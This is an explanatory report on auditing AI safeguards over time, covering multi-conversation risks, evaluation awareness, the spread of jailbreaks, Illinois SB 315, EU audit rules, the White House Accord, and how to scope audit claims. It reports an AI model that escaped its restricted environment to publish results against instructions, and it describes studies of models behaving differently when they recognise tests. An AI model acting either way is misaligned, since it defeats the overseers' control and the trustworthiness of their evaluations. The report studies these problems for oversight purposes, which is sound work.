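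Some risks appear only across several conversations. On Monday a person might reveal an intention to hurt someone, and on Thursday ask a question that would seem harmless without Monday's chat. A test that scores one conversation at a time cannot detect this. OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes and keeps them for a limited time, so that warnings from earlier conversations can be used in later ones.

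Testers could have simulated long conversations before launch, as OpenAI has since done, but they would first have had to realise that such conversations mattered. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Tests that matched real use in spring 2024 could have been unrepresentative by spring 2025, even if neither the tests nor the model had changed.

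A period audit can catch this problem if the auditor deliberately selects long conversations and reads the late replies. If the auditor does this during the reporting window, rather than after it closes, when they can only record what went wrong, the developer may be able to repair the safeguard before more people rely on it.

The same difficulty arises when a model works alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks, which the company was using internally with limited access and close monitoring. The model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published the results on a public website, because its task came with instructions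 for participants to publish there. Earlier models had given up when they met the restriction.

Many of the safeguards judged one action at a time. A long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole task. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave no catch rate, and the replay covered only known failures.

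Longer tests before internal use might have exposed some of this behaviour, but the most useful tests came from watching the model fail in real work. OpenAI's monitoring caught the failures and allowed the company to act on them, so a period audit would mainly have added independent confirmation that the monitor ran and the suspension took effect. An audit limited to public products would not have covered the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should include systems a developer uses internally.

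### The model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so in written reasoning, and acting on it. Recognition makes a test result misleading only when it changes the model's behaviour, and that change is much harder to measure than recognition itself.

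*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise evaluations by showing them 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking which kind each was. The researchers wrote or collected 20 ways of asking the question and, for each model, used the set of up to five that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. Each transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that were "evaluation". From these scores they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

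These figures measure what models can tell when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. They did not measure whether models change their behaviour. Their transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript also explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. This effect remained even when the researchers had another model rewrite up to the last nine messages. That matters to developers who build tests by replaying real conversations with a new model.

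According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a study published on 3 November 2026 by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning included statements that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave well only when they recognise a test.

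The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the genuine warning for a trick. The cases in which models guessed correctly may also have been easier in other ways, so these figures don't prove that the guess caused the difference. The researchers warn that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

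An outside experiment found the more worrying pattern, in which a model cheated less when told its behaviour was being measured. In November 2026, peralice put two of Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Because only that line changed, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between tests and real use. But it comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

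Developers can also use tools that read a model's internal states. In a review of test transcripts described in Anthropic's launch report for Mythos 5.2, an investigator used such tools and a judge then scored the evidence. The judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission, because a reader can't tell from the 43% whether to trust the safety results less or treat them as conservative.

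To estimate the effect of recognising tests, Anthropic suppressed the associated internal activity in an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The model then cooperated with misuse somewhat more often, while other results changed little, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean that the model is more willing to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would wonder this with real users too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

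Evaluation awareness made OpenAI's models look worse on one test and Fable 5.2 look better on another, and it had little effect in other experiments, so subtracting a fixed amount from every test score can't correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because a model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

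More realistic pre-release tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI already tests new models on past conversations. The blogger ngloverr, describing a replay of 1.3 million of them, reports that the models can barely detect that they are being tested. The method works less well when the model has to use tools. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model may detect inconsistencies in the tools' simulated replies. Later models may also detect test settings that earlier ones did not.

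A period audit has an advantage here, because the auditor can examine records of conversations that nobody staged. Hsu and Arnesen needed such records to find the gap. An auditor who made the same comparison during the reporting window could catch a safeguard that works better in tests than in use, but after the window could only record the difference. The advantage disappears when the auditor sends prepared requests through the live service, since the model may recognise those as tests too. The problem can also occur in real use, as a model said it was being evaluated in up to 23.5% of the real Codex cases.

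### Attackers learn after launch

Before launch, a few testers attack a safeguard for a limited time. After launch, anyone with an account can attack it, learn from each refusal and share what works. Developers have good reason not to publish full details of successful attacks, because others could copy them, so the clearest evidence is indirect.

Suppose a safeguard would take one expert 240 hours to break, forty times as long as UK AISI needed with GPT-5.5. A hundred amateurs who each spend three hours a week on it and share their results put in 300 hours a week. Even if their time is only half as productive as the expert's, that equals 150 expert hours a week, so they will pass the 240-hour mark in the second week after launch. Even an accurate pre-release test that found no way to break the safeguard in 40 hours could therefore be out of date within two weeks.

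Withdrawing a published method may not stop it from spreading. In a harmless example from OpenAI, its long-running model published results without permission, including a new technique for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A working jailbreak could spread in the same way, though its users would be less likely to cite their source.

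More pre-release testing makes attacks harder because the developer can repair the weaknesses testers find, but testers can't try a method nobody has thought of yet. A period audit may also miss a new attack, because if the attack fools the classifier, the service's records may show an ordinary conversation. The auditor can still establish how the company responded. Suppose the company's logs show the first successful use of a jailbreak on 10 May and an effective block on 30 May. The jailbreak was usable for 20 days, a delay that no pre-release test could have measured.

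### Testing again at every update

Repeating evaluations whenever a model changes is far better than relying on results from the original launch, but it catches a bad update only when the developer is already measuring the property that gets worse. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it, and the update passed because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Repeating those tests every week would have produced the same reassuring result.

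Re-evaluating a model after each update is less useful against faults in the serving system, because someone has to decide which changes count as updates. On 29 August 2025, Anthropic's engineers made a routine change to how traffic was distributed, which few companies would treat as a reason to test a model again. To test after every such change, a developer would have to use the live system, cover all its platforms and server types, and send enough separate requests to notice a fault affecting fewer than one in a hundred. It would then be monitoring continuously rather than testing at each update.

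Running tests made up of short conversations more often will not show what happens in long ones. A model that detects an evaluation can detect it again next month, and its successor will probably be better at doing so. A safeguard that resisted every known attack on 1 June may fail on 20 June, even though the developer has changed nothing, because someone has found a new attack.

A period audit can also be out of date by the time it is published. A report on April to September might appear in November, after the developer has replaced the model and rewritten the system prompt. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight.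 They also propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that a biology classifier screened every request would lapse when the developer opened a new access route, and would stay lapsed until someone had checked that the classifier covered that route.

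## What laws and agreements ask auditors to conclude

Suppose again that an engineer loosens a biology classifier's blocking threshold in June, and in July the company opens an access route without connecting the classifier to it. Whether an auditor reports either change depends on the question the auditor has to answer, and few laws or agreements specify that question for audits of AI developers.

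The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes Illinois the first American state to require yearly audits of AI safeguards. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and a separate EU code of practice commits AI developers to assess themselves and allow outside testing. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six American technology companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

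| | Who is examined | How often | Against what | Does an outsider judge past operation? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | Yearly, from 2028 | One section of the Act, including the developer's own safety framework | Yes, but over no stated period | State officials and the public, with redactions |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines | At least yearly | The Act's duties and any codes of conduct the platform has joined | Yes, over a stated period | Regulators in full, the public without confidential parts |
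| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they sign | Outside tests around a release, self-assessment at least yearly | The developer's own framework and risk limits | No, the developer judges itself | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Not stated | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | Unclear | A committee of the company's board |

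### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. They apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

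A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The biology classifier is therefore in scope, but safeguards for people who mention suicide are not. Safeguards against a person who directs a model through a cyberattack step by step also seem to be out of scope, because a human oversees the attack.

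Law firms disagree about how much of the Act the auditor must check. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026) describe an audit of only the framework requirements. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of the section that deals with frameworks, the reading closest to the enacted text.

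That text calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which is headed "Frontier AI framework" but contains several other duties. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who follows the text therefore has to compare the company's public claims about these safeguards with its practice, which readers would not infer from the phrase "framework requirements".

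Section 10 does not include the duties to register and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or the whistleblower protections. If a developer hid an incident from the state, the auditor might have to report it only if the framework promised such reports or the developer had also made a false public statement.

The narrower reading is stronger. Section 10 creates the audit duty and repeats "this Section" when it lists what the report must contain. Where the drafters meant the whole statute, as when they gave auditors access to unredacted documents, they wrote "this Act". Section 17 gives the broader reading some support. It lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. It would be odd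 to expect this of a federal audit if the Illinois audit left incident reporting out.

The auditor has to judge what the developer did as well as what it wrote down. The report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. If the developer promises in its framework that a classifier screens every request for dangerous biology, the auditor would need records showing that the classifier ran, in addition to the framework and the classifier's design documents.

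The weakness is that the developer writes most of the criteria. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address, but not how well any safeguard must perform. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has little to check. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which gives it a reason to promise less. Cooley also warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. The developer can change its framework during the year if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so an auditor would have to judge a failure against the version in force when it happened.

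The Illinois Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it does not set the dates that the audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it. The duty to have a framework and the duty to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who reported at the end of March 2028 would have three months of compliance with the new duties to examine, while one who reported in December would have almost a year. Later audits could also leave gaps. The text does not clearly forbid one audit from covering January to June 2028 and the next from covering January to June 2029, which would leave the six months between them unexamined.

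The Act does not set an assurance level either. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, that phrase usually refers to the rules for financial statement audits, in which auditors seek reasonable assurance. Those rules were not written for biology classifiers, and SOC 2 reports, the closest model, come under separate attestation standards, though a lawyer could still argue that reasonable assurance applies here. The Act also requires a "description" of whether the developer complied, not an opinion at a stated level of confidence. Readers may have to infer the level from the report's account of its methods, which the Act requires.

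Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access are also entitled only to a redacted version. Cooley's summary says the developer provides "the audit report" to the state and does not mention redactions there, but the legal text and the other firms' summaries do.

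The developer redacts the report itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one. Public safety would be an obvious reason to redact details of how someone got past a biology classifier, so officials might learn that a safeguard failed without learning how.

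The audit requirement may be changed or removed before 2028. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from inconsistent and costly state laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers the Illinois Act more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws, because those don't require audits. But the firm says it is far from clear that a challenge will come.

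### The European rules

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission designates a service as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it as such a service.

European law specifies several things that Illinois law does not. The audit report must state the period it covers. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the Commission's detailed rules for these audits, requires a reasonable level of assurance. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, and the opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

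The criteria also go further than a company's own promises. Platforms must assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. If a platform says it stops recommending self-harm videos to teenagers, the auditor has to consider both whether the platform carried out the measure and whether it worked. The law sets no numerical threshold for "effective", so the auditor still needs to find a benchmark and defend it.

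The delegated regulation provides for testing algorithms, such as those that choose which posts a user sees, as well as examining internal controls and analysing data. Samples must account for changes to the service during the audit period and for features such as personalisation. A test on one account in one week would be a poor basis for a conclusion about the whole year. An auditor of AI safeguards would face the same problem if a classifier's threshold changed partway through the year.

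Regulators receive the full report, but the platform may remove confidential information from the version it publishes. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify rejecting any of them. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to recommend improvements where there are material deviations, but it doesn't require the developer to respond to those recommendations.

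The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with AI safeguards, but its requirements are less like an audit covering a set period. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, signatories agree to monitor those models after release and to give independent evaluators adequate free access for that purpose. They also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model as part of their risk assessment, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

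These outsiders test models but do not have to conclude whether the developer's controls operated throughout the year. The developer makes that judgement itself at least every 12 months. It assesses whether it has kept to its own framework, records any lapses, and sends the assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. A developer that promised full coverage in its framework but left the classifier off an access route for three months would have to record the lapse. But if the developer had not noticed the gap, it would probably miss it in the self-assessment too.

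### Proposals in California and Congress

Several American proposals focus much more on who may examine AI developers than on what the examiners must conclude. In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Participation would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Each organisation would have applied the standards in a plan approved by the Attorney General, withdrawn certification from models that fell short, and reported yearly to the Attorney General and the legislature. The power to withdraw certification would have given organisations a reason to keep monitoring models after release, but such monitoring is not the same as giving an opinion on a fixed period.

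California's AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have ordered any audits, so it left their frequency and criteria to other laws. AB 1405 and SB 813 were both still bills at the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed California legislation to accredit and assess independent organisations that governments could use to examine AI developers, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). The newspaper does not name the bill, but the purpose it describes resembles that of SB 813.

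In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to admit "independent verification organisations". *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies the bill as H.R. 9925. Diario Libre, citing POLITICO, reports that the requirement would apply only above high thresholds for yearly revenue and spending on computing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company could support the verification requirement, but his statement did not endorse the whole bill.

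Press accounts of the bill are vague about what auditors would have to conclude. Diario Libre describes verifiers who check that developers build models within safety limits, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes third-party reviews of safety. Either description could fit a test before launch, a review of company policies, or an audit of six months of records. The bill was still a proposal in mid-September 2026, and it lapses if it is not law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027.

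A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act also centres on licensing. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers hire. So far, Virginia has only directed state officials, through SB 384, to evaluate whether such a system would be feasible and what effect it would have.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the one-page Accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to run internal controls during training and deployment, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The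 Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

To an accountant, whether a safeguard operates as the company intended is a question about operating effectiveness. But the company decides what it intends, so after the engineer loosens the classifier's threshold in June, the classifier may miss more dangerous requests and still operate as intended. Under the Illinois Act, the change would be a deviation only if the framework had set the threshold or required a review that nobody carried out. The European platform standard, if it applied to the classifier, would require the auditor to consider whether the safeguard was still effective.

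The access route without a classifier is a clearer failure, since the company forgot to connect one. But the Accord uses the present tense and sets no reporting window. If the company repaired the gap in October and the outsider arrived in November, the outsider could truthfully report that the controls "are operating as intended". The words "auditor or evaluator" also allow a laboratory to test for a week without checking any records from earlier in the year.

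The Accord is not legally binding and creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The outside findings go to the board committee, and the companies did not commit to publishing them.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the omissions are clear from the Accord's wording.

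The signatories may still fill some of these gaps. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord states that putting its steps into law may later make sense. An interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline falls at about the start of February 2027.

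### Duties that apply at release

Illinois, California and New York also require a transparency report when a developer releases a model. In Illinois, the developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The largest developers' reports must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card like the one for GPT-5.5 can satisfy the requirement.

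The developer's own framework defines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A looser classifier threshold or a fault in how requests reach the servers might not count, because the model stays the same. An Illinois auditor would check whether the developer published the transparency reports that the Act requires, but a complete set would show little about whether the safeguards worked between releases.

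Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can also let federal officials check their most advanced models for dangers to national security before launch. The review is voluntary and can last up to a month (Newsday, 2026). A month is roughly the 20 business days that an independent evaluation often needs under the AEF-1 standard, so reviewers who get the full month could do a serious evaluation.

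Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not made its framework for this review public, which has annoyed smaller AI companies. Without the criteria, customers and other outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is or what it means for a model to have gone through it.

### Who would carry out the audits

Illinois has ordered an audit of AI developers that no licensed profession yet performs. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, but it does not require a licence, certificate or registration (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). No board admits or disciplines these auditors. The necessary skills are still split between accounting firms and AI laboratories, and the laboratories do not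 usually sign opinions on compliance.

The Malackowskis add that many of these laboratories have research relationships with the developers they would examine. Such relationships do not necessarily break the Act, although the Malackowskis say they do. The Act forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, but it expressly allows payment for services if the fee does not depend on the result. An unpaid research partnership might therefore raise doubts about independence without breaking this rule. Latham & Watkins still expects the requirements to limit the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term.

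The Malackowskis argue that professions form after a need for them appears, so they do not regard the missing profession as a flaw in the law. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. They also credit the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession around examining companies. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have an interest in such a profession forming.

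The history supports them only in part. New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, so the profession already existed when the securities laws greatly increased demand for it. The Digital Services Act is a closer precedent. There was no established profession of platform auditors when the EU adopted it in 2022, yet accounting and consulting firms signed the first reports in 2024. Demand produced auditors within two years, though that alone doesn't show how good their audits were.

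According to Desai, two American organisations, the AICPA and AIUC, now offer a SOC 2 examination together with certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. This combines an accountant's examination of controls with quarterly technical tests of the system.

Demand will probably produce firms willing to sign Illinois reports before 2028, but the Act does little to keep out incompetent ones. It penalises developers, including those that fail to get an audit, but not auditors whose reports are careless or wrong. A certified public accountant could still lose a state licence for bad work, while a machine-learning laboratory has no such licence. A register like AB 1405's or a licensing system like the federal discussion draft's could impose some of that discipline on auditors. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

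## Choosing the claims, the controls and the reporting window

When the law doesn't specify what the auditor must examine, the company and the auditor have to agree before the work begins on which claims to test, which controls support each claim, which parts of the service to cover, and what reporting window to use. If those choices leave out the place where a safeguard fails, the report can mislead readers even if the auditor does all the later work correctly.

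### Rewriting a promise as a claim

A company that promises "We block dangerous biology requests" has not said which requests it means, where in its service it blocks them, how many it blocks or over what period. For example, the owner of a hypothetical chat service makes this promise, and the service handles 10 million conversations in 180 days. Of these, 98% come through the company's main app and the other 2%, or 200,000, come through a partner interface that another business has built into its own product.

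The company and its auditor could replace the promise with two claims:

- From day 1 to day 180, the classifier checked at least 99.9% of conversations on each access route before the user saw a reply.
- From day 1 to day 180, the classifier caught at least 95% of the conversations on each access route in which someone sought help to make, alter or spread a dangerous pathogen.

Each claim now has a scope, a rate and a period, but some terms still need definitions. The company has to list the pathogens it means, give examples of borderline requests and define "caught". In this service, the classifier blocks clear violations and escalates uncertain cases to a human reviewer, and the user gets no reply until the reviewer decides. Blocked and escalated requests both count as caught. If the service replied before the review finished, the 95% could include cases where the user already had the dangerous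 answer.

The words "on each access route" make the claim much stricter. A claim of 99.9% across the whole service would permit 10,000 unchecked conversations. The partner interface carries about 1,100 a day, so the classifier could be off there for nine days and the claim would still be true. A separate claim for each route would permit only 200 unchecked conversations on the partner interface, or a little over four hours' worth.

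The company relies on four controls:

| Control | Purpose | Frequency | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier checks every conversation | Block dangerous requests and escalate uncertain ones | Every request and reply, in about 55,600 conversations a day | Head of safety engineering | Log entry with time, route, model and classifier versions, score and result |
| A person reviews each escalation within 24 hours | Decide the cases the classifier could not | Whenever the classifier escalates | Manager of the review team | Case file with times of escalation and decision, reviewer and outcome |
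| A manager approves every threshold change | Stop staff from weakening the classifier without authority | Before each change | Head of safety policy | Change ticket with old and new thresholds, reason, approver and time |
| A regression test repeats a fixed set of prepared requests | Notice when the classifier gets worse | Weekly from day 1, so 26 runs | Head of testing | Result for each request, plus a repair ticket after any decline |

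Without the repair ticket in the last row, all four controls could operate as described while the classifier got worse every week. This is a reason to examine controls together as well as one at a time. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes the same point about testing. Testing components separately shows which one is weak, but it can miss weaknesses between components that each work alone, which combined tests can reveal.

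### Process claims and outcome claims

The 99.9% claim is a process claim, about what the company did, while the 95% claim is an outcome claim, about the result. The rate in the outcome claim is the classifier's recall, the share of all truly violating conversations that it catches.

An auditor can test the process claim fairly directly by matching the service's conversations with the classifier's log. The outcome claim is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody has a list of the dangerous conversations the classifier missed, so the auditor has to estimate how many there were. The company also has less control over the outcome. If attackers learn a new trick on day 100, recall may fall even though staff carried out every control as described.

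An outcome rate also depends on the mix of attempts. Suppose the service receives 900 crude attempts and 100 skilled ones, and the classifier catches all the crude attempts but only half of the skilled ones. Its recall is 95%. If crude attempts rise to 9,900, recall rises to 99.5%, although the classifier still misses half of the skilled attempts. The company should report results separately for different kinds of attempt where it can tell them apart.

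An audit of a misuse safeguard should include both process and outcome claims. Companies will probably prefer process claims, since they can make sure of meeting them, but a process claim establishes only that the classifier ran, not that it protected anyone. An outcome claim alone is also insufficient, because an auditor estimating recall from a sample could easily miss a classifier that was off for a day on a small route.

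### How testable are real claims?

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, meant to stop people from using the model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is detailed enough for an outsider to sort its claims by how well an auditor could test them.

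| What Anthropic wrote, in brief | Could an auditor test it as written? |
|---|---|
| It will reassess whether the safeguards are sufficient at least once a year | Yes, from a dated assessment |
| If it learns of a meaningful change that could weaken its case, it will investigate and correct the problem within 30 days | Partly, because the deadline is clear but "meaningful" is not |
| It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less" | Partly, because there is a rate but no cut-off for "highly effective" |
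| It expects periods when the classifiers are down and harmful requests get answers to be "rare" | No, because there is no number of hours or incidents |
| Its safeguards place "significant obstacles" in the likeliest paths to harm | No, because there is no measure of difficulty |

The jailbreak forecast comes close to being an outcome claim. Over 180 days, even the looser end of its range allows such a jailbreak to be available on no more than 36 days. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as publicly known if people can readily find it with an internet search, so an auditor could record when each one became public and when the company blocked it. But many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, and Anthropic concedes that it is often unclear whether a slightly degraded answer still counts as highly effective. The company already grades answers against lists of expected details, so it could solve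 this by setting a minimum score in advance. Because the statement is a forecast, a higher rate would show that Anthropic had misjudged the risk, not that it had broken a commitment.

Anthropic defends the phrase "significant obstacles" by saying that nobody can quantify the risk of an AI-assisted weapon from real-world statistics. This is a good reason not to state a probability of catastrophe, but Anthropic can measure the effort needed to defeat a classifier, and did so in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. In that challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours of work each. A testable version of the claim would be that skilled testers, given 50 hours each during the reporting window, found no universal jailbreak of the deployed classifiers. The challenge can't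 support that claim because it used earlier classifiers. The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

A reader also has to check which dangers a claim covers. The ASL-3 rules concern four kinds of weapon, but the new classifiers at first covered only biological ones, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Even if an auditor found that the classifiers had run perfectly, that would not show whether there was any protection against chemical weapons. The claims can also change. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026 and says it has worked on improving the ASL-3 safeguards since launch, so an auditor has to use the wording in force during the reporting window.

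### Which routes, customers and suppliers to include

The audit's scope should start from a list of every way a person or program can get an answer from the company's models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers run many versions at once, including previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled but leave a riskier version unexamined, a mistake they call "portfolio blindness".

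A route's small share of traffic is a poor reason to leave it out of an audit. If 1,000 people seeking dangerous help chose among the example service's routes in the same proportions as other users, only 20 would use the partner interface. But most of the 1,000 might switch to it once they learned that its classifier was weaker.

Some customers are supposed to have weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens to develop vaccines. Anthropic exempts vetted customers from certain classifier actions and continues to monitor their use. Their conversations will look like failures if an auditor counts them under the ordinary claim, but if the auditor leaves them out, nobody checks whether the exemptions were justified. These customers need a separate claim, for example that the company vetted every exempted customer before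 granting access and reviewed each exemption during the window. The example service has no exempted customers.

The company also has to decide whether the audit will cover use by its own staff. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal use of the most advanced models before release remains largely outside external assurance. The example company excludes staff use from its audit and has to say so in its scope statement. The exclusion matters little if employees use the same app as everyone else, but much more if hundreds of them can use an unreleased, more capable model with no classifier.

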